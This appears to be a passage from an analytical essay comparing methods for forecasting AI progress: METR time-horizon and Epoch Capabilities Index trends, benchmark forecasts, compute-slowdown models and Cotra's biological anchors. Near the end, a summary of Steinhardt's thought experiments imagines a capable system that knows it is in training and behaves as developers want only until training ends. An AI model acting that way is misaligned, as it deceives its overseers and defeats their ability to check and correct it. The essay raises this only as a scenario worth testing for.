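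The faster trend has held since then. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, scores grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026, while the old rate gives about 159. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. This test isn't fully independent, because the data used to fit the faster rate included the first four months of the forecast period. The later acceleration that METR found at Anthropic included unreleased models, and the public frontier across all companies showed no second break in the trend through September 2026.

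A forecaster could also watch for breaks in the trend and refit quickly. In simulations with moderate noise, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. With so many false alarms, the 2024 break was weak evidence of a real acceleration when it first appeared, but more than two years of growth at the new rate have made that evidence much stronger.

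### A year of time horizons

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. If the horizon doubles every T days, the forecast horizon on that date is 60 minutes × 2^(346/T).

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's original trend of about seven months | 3.2 hours |
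| 131 days | METR's fit to models since 2023 | 6.3 hours |
| 89 days | METR's fit to models since 2024 | 15 hours |

METR's value for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. The original trend was too low by a factor of almost four, and the 89-day trend was too high by about a quarter.

The 89-day trend had an unfair advantage because METR fitted it in January 2026 to models that included Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The fit therefore already used data from most of the period it was supposed to predict. A fair test needs an estimate from early 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. That estimate would have given a forecast of about 5 to 14 hours. This would have been more accurate than the forecast from the seven-month trend, which most careful forecasters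 would have preferred because it rested on six years of data.

The 60-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 aren't quite comparable, because METR changed its fitting procedure between the two estimates. On 3 March 2026 it removed a term that had made the curves too shallow, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 before the change was about 14.5 hours, which would make the 89-day trend look almost perfect and the 207-day trend look even worse.

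The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The drop comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the results legitimate. Even a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes implies a doubling about every four months, so growth is still faster than the original trend when the public tasks are excluded.

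People close to the data also underestimated the change. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member explains that the best measured horizon a month earlier had been about five hours, and that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, or nearly two doublings in a year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours by early February, which is already one and a quarter doublings.

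This backtest will be harder to repeat for later models. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models can do almost all of it. The trend may well continue, but METR needs longer tasks to measure it.

### Benchmark forecasts for early 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for particular benchmarks, and the dates for some of those forecasts have now passed. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They extended the trend in the best models' ratings in a straight line, then used an S-curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores.

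Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 6 points below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had predicted for the best agents in January. The gap is smaller than their method's typical error of 9.5 points in backtests. Their forecast of 54% for agents with simple tools is harder to check because companies' own results can come from more careful set-ups than the one Pimpale and colleagues used.

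Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them mostly to models from before o1 and hadn't allowed for growth in test-time compute. But the forecast for the best agents turned out slightly too high, possibly in part because some of the benchmark's tests were faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a score of 87% may not have been legitimately achievable. The researchers had assumed a ceiling of 100%, which pushed the forecast up, while their reliance on older models pushed it down.

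OpenAI also found that leading models' training data had included some of the problems, which can raise scores without improving skill. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed". So the forecast of the score was fairly good, but the score had become a poor guide to coding ability.

The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1, the level of a human expert, around December. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts at the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had sometimes or always failed. This suggests that progress was faster than predicted, but METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, so its results don't convert directly to the benchmark's scale. The 95% range for reaching 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is wide enough to be difficult to prove wrong.

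### Which relations stay put

Trends over time can hide changes in how scores relate to compute. Zhang and colleagues compared the best scores reached with the same amount of pre-training compute in different periods. These scores were stable on tests of knowledge and multi-step reasoning but kept rising in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit on most tests, and mathematics was again the main exception.

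Smaller models improved greatly at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score for a model with 13 billion parameters on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast that assumed a fixed relation between model size and mathematics scores would have been far too low, although the same assumption worked well for several other skills.

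This helps explain how a combined score such as the ECI can stay on trend while one ability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete. A jump in mathematics affects only some of the benchmarks, and slower progress on others partly offsets it.

### If compute slows down

Extrapolating a line fitted to dates also assumes that companies will keep increasing their compute as fast as before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what would happen if that growth slowed.

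They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and that better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments, E:

Y = F(A·C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

As in the earlier model of AI research, β reflects the difficulty of finding new ideas (it is not METR's slope) and λ the value of extra effort. When E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then

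growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in A·C. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. So if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, so the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. The horizon then doubles about every seven months if compute grows fourfold a year, as in METR's original trend, and about every 14 months if compute only doubles each year.

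OpenAI projects that growth in its compute will slow from about 2028. Taking this slowdown into account, a model with a 50% time horizon of one month is forecast for 2033, compared with 2029 if the simple trend continues. For a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

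The evidence for a constant γ is limited. In the only two model families examined, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, methods stayed nearly the same while compute varied, and horizons rose with compute along roughly parallel lines on a logarithmic graph, though the lines flattened somewhat at the top. The theory also assumes that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a feedback loop in which AIs that do research speed up their own improvement. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

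The year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 is a more serious problem for the theory. The horizon grew twelvefold in 346 days. With the same constants, this would require compute to grow about 19-fold a year, but it actually grew four- to fivefold. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably explain much of the gap, and the theory does not model them separately. It therefore seems more useful for estimating the effect of a slowdown in compute than for predicting when growth will speed up.

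Task length may not keep growing at its recent rate. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it is now growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

### When do curves bend?

Critics of AI forecasts often argue that exponential growth must eventually flatten, forming an S-curve, or sigmoid. In the May 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees but objects that this isn't enough to predict when the flattening will start.

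He gives several examples of people who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in certain countries were about to level off, and they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would slow, but the next model released scored above their forecast.

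The mathematics supports Alexander on this. An S-curve with a ceiling K grows at the rate r·(1 − y/K), where r is the initial growth rate and y is the present value. Suppose time horizons have a ceiling of 100 hours and the best model is at 12. Growth is then only 12% slower than at the start, so a doubling time that began at 97 days has lengthened to 110. METR's estimates are far too imprecise to show this change, since they are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Until growth has slowed a great deal, an estimate of the ceiling depends mostly on the formula chosen for the curve.

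But the same imprecision makes a single result above the Wharton curve weak evidence against it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* notes that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the second model is clearly better. Alexander chose his examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often people call a plateau too early. He also cites the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

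He thinks the best approach is to model what drives the trend, as Whitfill and colleagues do. For people who distrust all such models, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted t years has this chance of ending within the next s years:

s / (t + s)

If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026. The median forecast is that it will continue for seven more years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

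The weak point is the start date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary. The faster growth in the ECI began in April 2024, about two years before he wrote, so the same formula gave it a 50% chance of ending within another two years. Both calculations are correct, but the first is about whether AI keeps improving at all and the second is about whether it keeps improving at the recent rate. A trend can also end because growth speeds up, as the previous one did.

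### Does novelty have a trend?

The trends so far are in amounts, such as points or hours, but one could also extrapolate the arrival of new kinds of ability. Michael Dickens makes this case in Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026). In 2021, AI couldn't do arithmetic reliably and wrote only short snippets of code. By August 2026, it was writing programs on its own and settling old mathematical conjectures. Since AI has kept gaining skills, Dickens argues that the simplest extrapolation is that it will gain more, and that someone who expects it to stop needs a reason. He thinks many people instead expect AI to improve only at what it already does, such as coding.

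This is a good reply to anyone who treats today's list of abilities as permanent, as a reader of Andrew Ng's 2016 table might have done. It also makes Dickens sceptical of multi-year projects that leave people to do whatever AI is bad at now. But he says he isn't predicting which skills AI will gain, or in what order.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies a similar argument to methods. Some researchers think human-level AI must be far away because language models can't lead to it without a new paradigm. Alexander replies that new paradigms have arrived repeatedly: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and test-time compute in 2024. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so Lindy's Law gives a median of nine more years until something equally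 important, and a 25% chance that it comes within three.

The rule does badly just before a long gap ends. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have implied about a 2% chance of an advance of that size within a year, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. This doesn't refute the rule, because 2% chances sometimes come up. But six landmarks are too few to test it, and people chose them after seeing which ideas succeeded. Alexander himself expects faster progress than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so much.

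He also argues that if language models stop improving, companies will try the alternatives they already have, find one that works, and continue from the same point at the same rate. The history of the ECI supports only part of this. Reasoning models built on earlier progress, but the growth rate nearly doubled around the time they appeared. In the case of airspeed, the record stopped rising because nobody paid for the next generation of engines.

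The claim that AI will gain some new skill is hard to get wrong, because people can divide abilities as finely as they like and will always find something that last year's models couldn't do. To test the claim properly, someone would have to list the tasks in advance, set a pass mark for each, and count how many of them AI systems pass each year.

Suppose such a list had 100 tasks that no system could do, and systems passed 20 of them in the first year. A forecaster might expect them to pass about a fifth of the remaining tasks in the second year, and could be quite accurate about the total. For any particular task, though, the forecaster could say only that it had a 20% chance that year, or about 67% over five years if the rate held. These figures probably overstate the chances for the hardest tasks, because systems tend to pass the easier ones first.

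A figure of 67% is still useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous ability, and it is much better than assuming the ability will never come. But the figure comes from counting tasks on a list, so a more accurate forecast for one of those tasks requires information about that task, such as how hard it is and what a system would need to do it.

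## Forecasting from causes and task difficulty instead of trends

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, or does very badly, he prefers to estimate their difficulty from first principles, starting with what the human brain needs in order to do them.

He gives robotics and remote office work as examples. Neither had good benchmarks when he wrote in March 2025, and he expected every system would have scored badly on such tests. Benchmark scores rarely rise in a straight line, so a linear forecast from those low scores, which might not reach 100% for decades or centuries, would be a poor guide to when robots will improve.

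### Extrapolations that missed the next kind of AI

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over various jobs. They assumed that programmers had to write rules for every contingency, which was a fair description of most software at the time. Deep learning removed that requirement, since nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Clearly specified tasks may still be easier for AI, but now because developers can more easily use reinforcement learning on them.

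Economists described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. The leading systems of 2012 to 2019 learned from labelled examples and were good at tasks such as predicting the right label for a new image. Then developers built systems that write and draw. The economists' description is still accurate in a narrow sense, because a language model predicts the next token. But someone who knew that prediction would get cheaper couldn't have inferred that a model good enough at predicting text would write computer programs.

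Erdil finds a similar mistake in a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu combined estimates that language models could affect 20% of tasks, that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, that it would save 30% of the labour cost, and that labour makes up half of the total cost. This gives

share of tasks affected = 20% × 23% = 4.6%

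cost saving on those tasks = 30% × 50% = 15%

gain in productivity = 4.6% × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

The 20% and 23% describe the AI of the early 2020s, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. If AI could instead do 60% of tasks within ten years, and automation was worthwhile for 70% of those, the same savings per task would produce a gain of 7.4%, about nine times as large. The 60% and 70% are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on holding AI's abilities fixed. Erdil accepts Acemoglu's result as a reasonable estimate for better versions of existing language models, but he doesn't think that's what AI will be in ten years.

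Forecasts from first principles have failed, just as extrapolations have. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discusses this forecast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI had not been developed by then.

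Yudkowsky explains the failure by separating three things that determine the date: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. His forecast combined a good trivial forecast of hardware with a guess about what that hardware would be enough for.

Erdil cites Ray Kurzweil as a favourable example. In 1999, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. It is too early to tell whether he was right. Even this first-principles forecast relied on a trend for its date, because it depended on Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips.

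### An estimate from the brain

Erdil treats the brain as proof that a certain amount of resources is enough. For any mental task that people can do, he argues, a developer could build a neural network that does it with:

- 10^15 FLOP per second while the network runs, roughly what the brain is thought to perform
- 10^24 FLOP of training, because a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30
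- as much training data as a person encounters in a lifetime
- a training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10^45 FLOP

The size of the human genome limits the algorithm's size, and physics limits the search by restricting how much useful computation evolution could have done.

Developers can already supply the computing power and, for most tasks, the data. If AI still can't do everything people can, Erdil concludes, the algorithms must be worse than the brain's. Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find better ones. He therefore spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from the total that people have spent so far up to 10^45 FLOP. He expects that total to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which is three orders of magnitude, so

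probability of success by 2030 = 3 / (45 − s)

where 10^s is the total so far. He puts this total somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. The higher figure gives 3/15, or 20%, which is the result he reports, and the lower one gives 3/19, or 16%. He then suggests halving the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true probability is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training and test-time compute.

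The upper limit affects the result much more than the starting total does:

| Upper limit of the search | Starting from 10^26 | Starting from 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP | 33% | 60% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 20% | 27% |
| 10^45 FLOP | 16% | 20% |

Erdil chose 10^45 FLOP as the upper limit because evolution can't have used more than that, but human researchers should need far less, since they can learn from partial successes and discard whole families of bad ideas. The even spread doesn't account for this, because it makes success between 10^44 and 10^45 FLOP as likely as success between 10^30 and 10^31. Someone who kept the same limits but put half the probability below 10^35 and half above it would get 30% instead of 20%. The facts about the brain support the claim that human-level AI is possible with a finite search, but the 20% comes mostly from the distribution Erdil chose to represent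 his uncertainty.

Erdil's argument about the order in which AI will master tasks makes more informative use of the brain. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks that are easy for people, such as seeing and walking, are hard for machines. Evolution has had far longer to refine perception and movement than scientific reasoning, so the brain's algorithms for perception and movement are probably excellent. Erdil therefore expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and the brain's algorithms aren't especially good. He expects the need for scientific skills to make a job easier to automate, whereas a well-known study of which jobs language models could affect treated it as a sign that a job would resist automation.

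AI's progress in mathematics since then fits his prediction. But it could also have happened mainly because a program can check many of the answers in mathematics, so laboratory science would be a better test.

### Biological anchors

The fullest forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which includes a model written in Python. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had asked her that year to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*.

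Epoch AI's summary of the report explains the method. Cotra asked when some project could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, then how quickly that amount would become affordable. Since nobody had trained such a model, she based the compute estimate on several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

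| Anchor | Typical training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

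The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these figures are far too low.

The horizon is roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Reading the question may be enough if the task is to answer a true-or-false question, but it might take years if the task is to run a company. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one to about 12 days, and the long one to about 32 years. Each useful lesson takes more compute when the horizon is longer, so the long-horizon network needs about 100,000 times as much compute as the short-horizon one. She considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

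To estimate when enough computation would be affordable, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on a training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

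Yudkowsky's objection to Moravec applies here too. The anchors compare the brain with AI as if both used computation in the same way, but a designer might need far less computation than the brain or far more, depending on how well they understood intelligence. Yudkowsky is confident that a human-level mind could run on less computation than the brain uses, partly because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. The brain therefore has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another.

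*Open Thread 422*, a post on Alexander's blog, includes a more specific objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra assumed that AI algorithms would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. He argues that these comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although the number was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020.

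Not knowing which year's algorithms the penalty applies to is a serious problem, because the forecasting model adds algorithmic progress from that year onwards. Suppose one forecaster applies the penalty to the algorithms of 2000 and another applies it to those of 2020. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, the algorithms of 2020 are about 190 times better. Their forecasts for the same future AI model therefore differ by a factor of about 190, even though both used the same evidence from kidneys and leaves.

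### What went wrong with the anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that most of Cotra's assumptions held up well, but that her date of around 2050 for transformative AI no longer seems plausible. Nobody can properly score that date yet because transformative AI hasn't arrived, but people can compare the growth rates she assumed with what happened.

In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute is the compute available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's assumptions imply that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while efficiency tripled each year according to Epoch AI's data.

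GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or 3 × 10^11 times as much. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, closing that gap takes log(3 × 10^11)/log G years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 21 |
| Algorithmic progress at the rate in her main source | 4.7-fold | 17 |
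| Algorithmic progress at the measured rate | 8.3-fold | 12 |
| All rates as measured | 10.7-fold | 11 |

Cotra's published median is later than the table's first row because she expected growth in affordability to slow down and gave weight to larger anchors. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for nine of the ten years between the table's first and last rows.

Her main source was a study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet. Alexander thinks the study was also misleading. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find,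 while the most advanced systems still had plenty. Measuring progress on a solved problem therefore gave a poor estimate for an unsolved one, which is close to Erdil's complaint about extrapolation.

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She spent much more on the anchors, which turned out to matter less, because a mistake in the starting requirement shifts the date only once, while a mistake in a growth rate adds up every year. The five orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons amount to nine years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than five at 10.7-fold.

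Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra's model for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A range for algorithmic progress that included a tripling each year would have made early dates much more likely. In 2023, Tom Davidson added research done by AI to the model, which moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

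Cotra also revised her forecast before most of these data existed. According to a summary of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress.

Some later forecasters have kept the structure of her model without the biology. The forecasting group AI Futures predicts when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its model bases the required effective compute on METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain. This replaces a doubtful comparison with measurements of real systems, but the forecaster still has to decide how long a time horizon AI would need to reach that point.

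### More than one way to succeed

Yudkowsky had also expected somebody to discover a new approach that made Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened. He counts only two changes in AI's trends, one in the growth of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He considers the 2024 change too small to explain Cotra's error. The earlier estimate for DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports him. Its gain in mathematics, where reinforcement learning works unusually well, was equivalent to using about 70 times as much compute, or less than two years of progress at the measured growth rate.

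But Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates didn't depend on a new approach appearing. AI would arrive early if existing methods worked quickly, and if they were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find something better. Suppose existing methods have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, and all other approaches together have an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds by then is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. For this reason, Cotra thought her model underestimated the chance of transformative AI at later dates.

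Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that a technology fails only if every way of building it fails. People learned to fly with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets, and proof that flapping wings wouldn't work would have ruled out none of these. Forecasters should therefore list the ways to achieve each part of a technology and look for a part that has only one. His example of such a bottleneck is in a proposed method of breeding human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back. He expects whole-genome synthesis to arrive sooner because researchers can try many chemical methods.

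This is a useful correction for people who find one obstacle and stop looking, but it can also make success seem too likely. The separate routes may share an obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, in which case multiplying their individual chances of failure would understate the chance that they all fail. Gwern's examples are also mostly technologies that worked, so they don't show how often people tried many routes and failed on all of them.

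### Would the trend survive a different history?

Forecasters can use causal reasoning to test a trend even when they don't have a causal model to replace it. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to do this in *Non-causal models* (2012). (He is not J. Scott Armstrong, who wrote the reviews of extrapolation.) Suppose a model uses a past trend T to make a prediction P about an outcome O. One asks whether history could plausibly have gone differently in either of these ways:

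- T changes, and so does P, but O stays the same.
- O changes, but T and P stay the same.

If either is easy to imagine, given what people know about the world, the trend probably doesn't determine the outcome.

Armstrong applied this test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who used the intervals and growth rates between the emergence of human brains, hunting, farming and industry to predict another economic revolution, probably from AI or copies of human brains. If the ancient world had had better crops or more animals to domesticate, farming might have begun much earlier. Hanson's method would then have predicted a different date for brain copies, although crops have no obvious connection with the difficulty of copying a brain. Brains might also have been much easier to preserve and scan. Copies would then have arrived sooner, but the history of farming would have been the same.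 Armstrong concluded that Hanson's model and a similar one by Kurzweil both failed the test.

He thought Moore's law passed this test. If Intel had gone bankrupt early, or someone had thought of a particular chip design sooner, the trend would probably have continued much as it did. Chipmakers had already kept it going through large changes in technology and in how people used computers.

One reader objected that the test just rewards trends with more data, since Moore's law had been through about 25 doublings and Hanson's model was based on about four transitions. Another pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. This suggests that the timing of farming was less accidental than Armstrong had assumed, and he agreed that it would count in Hanson's favour. He also admitted that nobody really knows what causes Moore's law. That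 is a weakness of the test, because a trend can pass when people know too little to imagine how it might have failed.

A scaling law for loss does better on the test than a trend in time horizons by date. If the leading companies had been founded in other countries, or five years later, the relation between compute and loss would probably be the same, because it depends on the networks and their training text and hardly at all on who pays for them. If OpenAI and its competitors had started training reasoning models in 2026 instead of 2024, time horizons up to early 2024 would be the same, and so would any forecast based on them, but time horizons in 2025 would probably have been shorter.

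The LessWrong entry *Counterfactual resiliency* states that a model that fails this test must be flawed, a stronger claim than Armstrong made. A fragile trend can still give good forecasts for a year or two if nothing disturbs it.

### Which way do the causes push?

Forecasters can also combine a trend with very simple causal knowledge, and there is experimental evidence on how much this helps. In *Causal Forces* (1993), J. Scott Armstrong and Collopy used 126 annual economic and demographic series, such as sales and inventories. For 104 of them, they could judge whether the underlying causes push the series up, push it down, support its current direction, oppose that direction, or pull it towards an average.

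Their program then combined four standard extrapolation methods, giving a trend less weight when it ran opposite to the direction expected from the causes. Adding information about the causes reduced the program's typical error by about 4% for forecasts one year ahead and 12% for forecasts six years ahead. It made forecasts slightly worse for the 25 series where the two researchers disagreed or were unsure about the causes.

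The gains were larger when the trend and the causes clearly conflicted. For example, a company with too much stock will try to reduce it, so a recent rise in its inventory is a poor reason to predict a further rise. For 20 series with this kind of conflict, Armstrong and Collopy compared a standard method that continues the recent trend with the assumption that nothing will change. Assuming no change reduced the typical error from 8.3% to 6.8% one year ahead, and from 19.9% to 11.9% six years ahead. Four other data sets, including Chinese epidemics and US Navy personnel, showed similar improvements. When the trend and the causes agreed, extrapolation had about half the error of assuming no change.

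None of the 79 series with clear causes had causes that simply supported the current direction, although standard extrapolation methods implicitly assume such causes. In AI, faster progress may attract more investment, a supporting cause, while rising costs oppose further growth in compute. A forecaster who isn't sure which is stronger should expect little benefit from this method. The study tested only whether known causes would keep pushing a series in a known direction, so it provides no evidence about causes that haven't appeared yet.

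### Looking for jumps and thinking about extremes

The history of technology offers some evidence about how often trends break. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases of technologies suddenly moving far ahead of their past trends. In 2020 it reported ten events that each amounted to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They included the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, measured by how fast a message could cross the ocean.

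These cases show that technology doesn't always advance smoothly. They're less useful for estimating how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts partly went looking for suspected jumps instead of choosing technologies at random. The number of jumps also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but physicists had been learning about the nucleus for decades.

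The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommended ways to anticipate what a jump in AI capabilities might bring in his 2022 essay *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*. Besides extrapolating from current systems, forecasters could look at what people do well and AI does badly, such as using tools, learning from few examples and planning far ahead. They could also imagine an extremely capable system that pursues some goal and ask what it would do. For instance, a system that understood it was in training might behave as its developers wanted until training ended.

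Nobody could have predicted that behaviour by extending the scores of 2022 models, because those models weren't capable enough to show it. But a thought experiment doesn't establish when a behaviour will appear, and it can describe a system that nobody will ever build. It's most useful for choosing what to test for, so that a forecaster has some measurements when the ability begins to appear.

### Adding a chance of something new

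A forecaster can combine these methods by starting with a trend and adding some probability that a new factor will change it. Suppose the chance that an important new factor arrives is 20% each year. The chance that at least one arrives within three years is

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, it will reach 212 three years later. To see how a new factor would change this forecast, we can suppose that it would add another 7 points a year, about as much as the change in 2024 did, and count only the first such factor to arrive.

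| When the new factor arrives | Probability | Score in September 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Not within three years | 51% | 212 |
| At the start of the third year | 13% | 219 |
| At the start of the second year | 16% | 226 |
| At the start of the first year | 20% | 233 |

The trend is still the most likely outcome, but the average rises to 219, and there is a one in five chance of a score 21 points above the trend. A forecaster who allowed only for an ordinary error of about 5 points would have considered such a score practically impossible.

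This calculation may count some progress twice. The 15 points a year already include the effect of reasoning models, and growth might slow if nothing replaced them. The 20% should therefore cover only factors that would raise growth above the trend, not those that keep it going. The table also leaves out setbacks for AI companies, such as a fall in investment, which would extend the forecast range downwards.

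The effect is larger for a task that AI can't do at all. Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 5% chance of mastering the task within three years using existing methods, and a 40% chance if a new factor arrives. The combined probability is 0.51 × 5% + 0.49 × 40%, or about 22%, more than four times the forecast without new factors.

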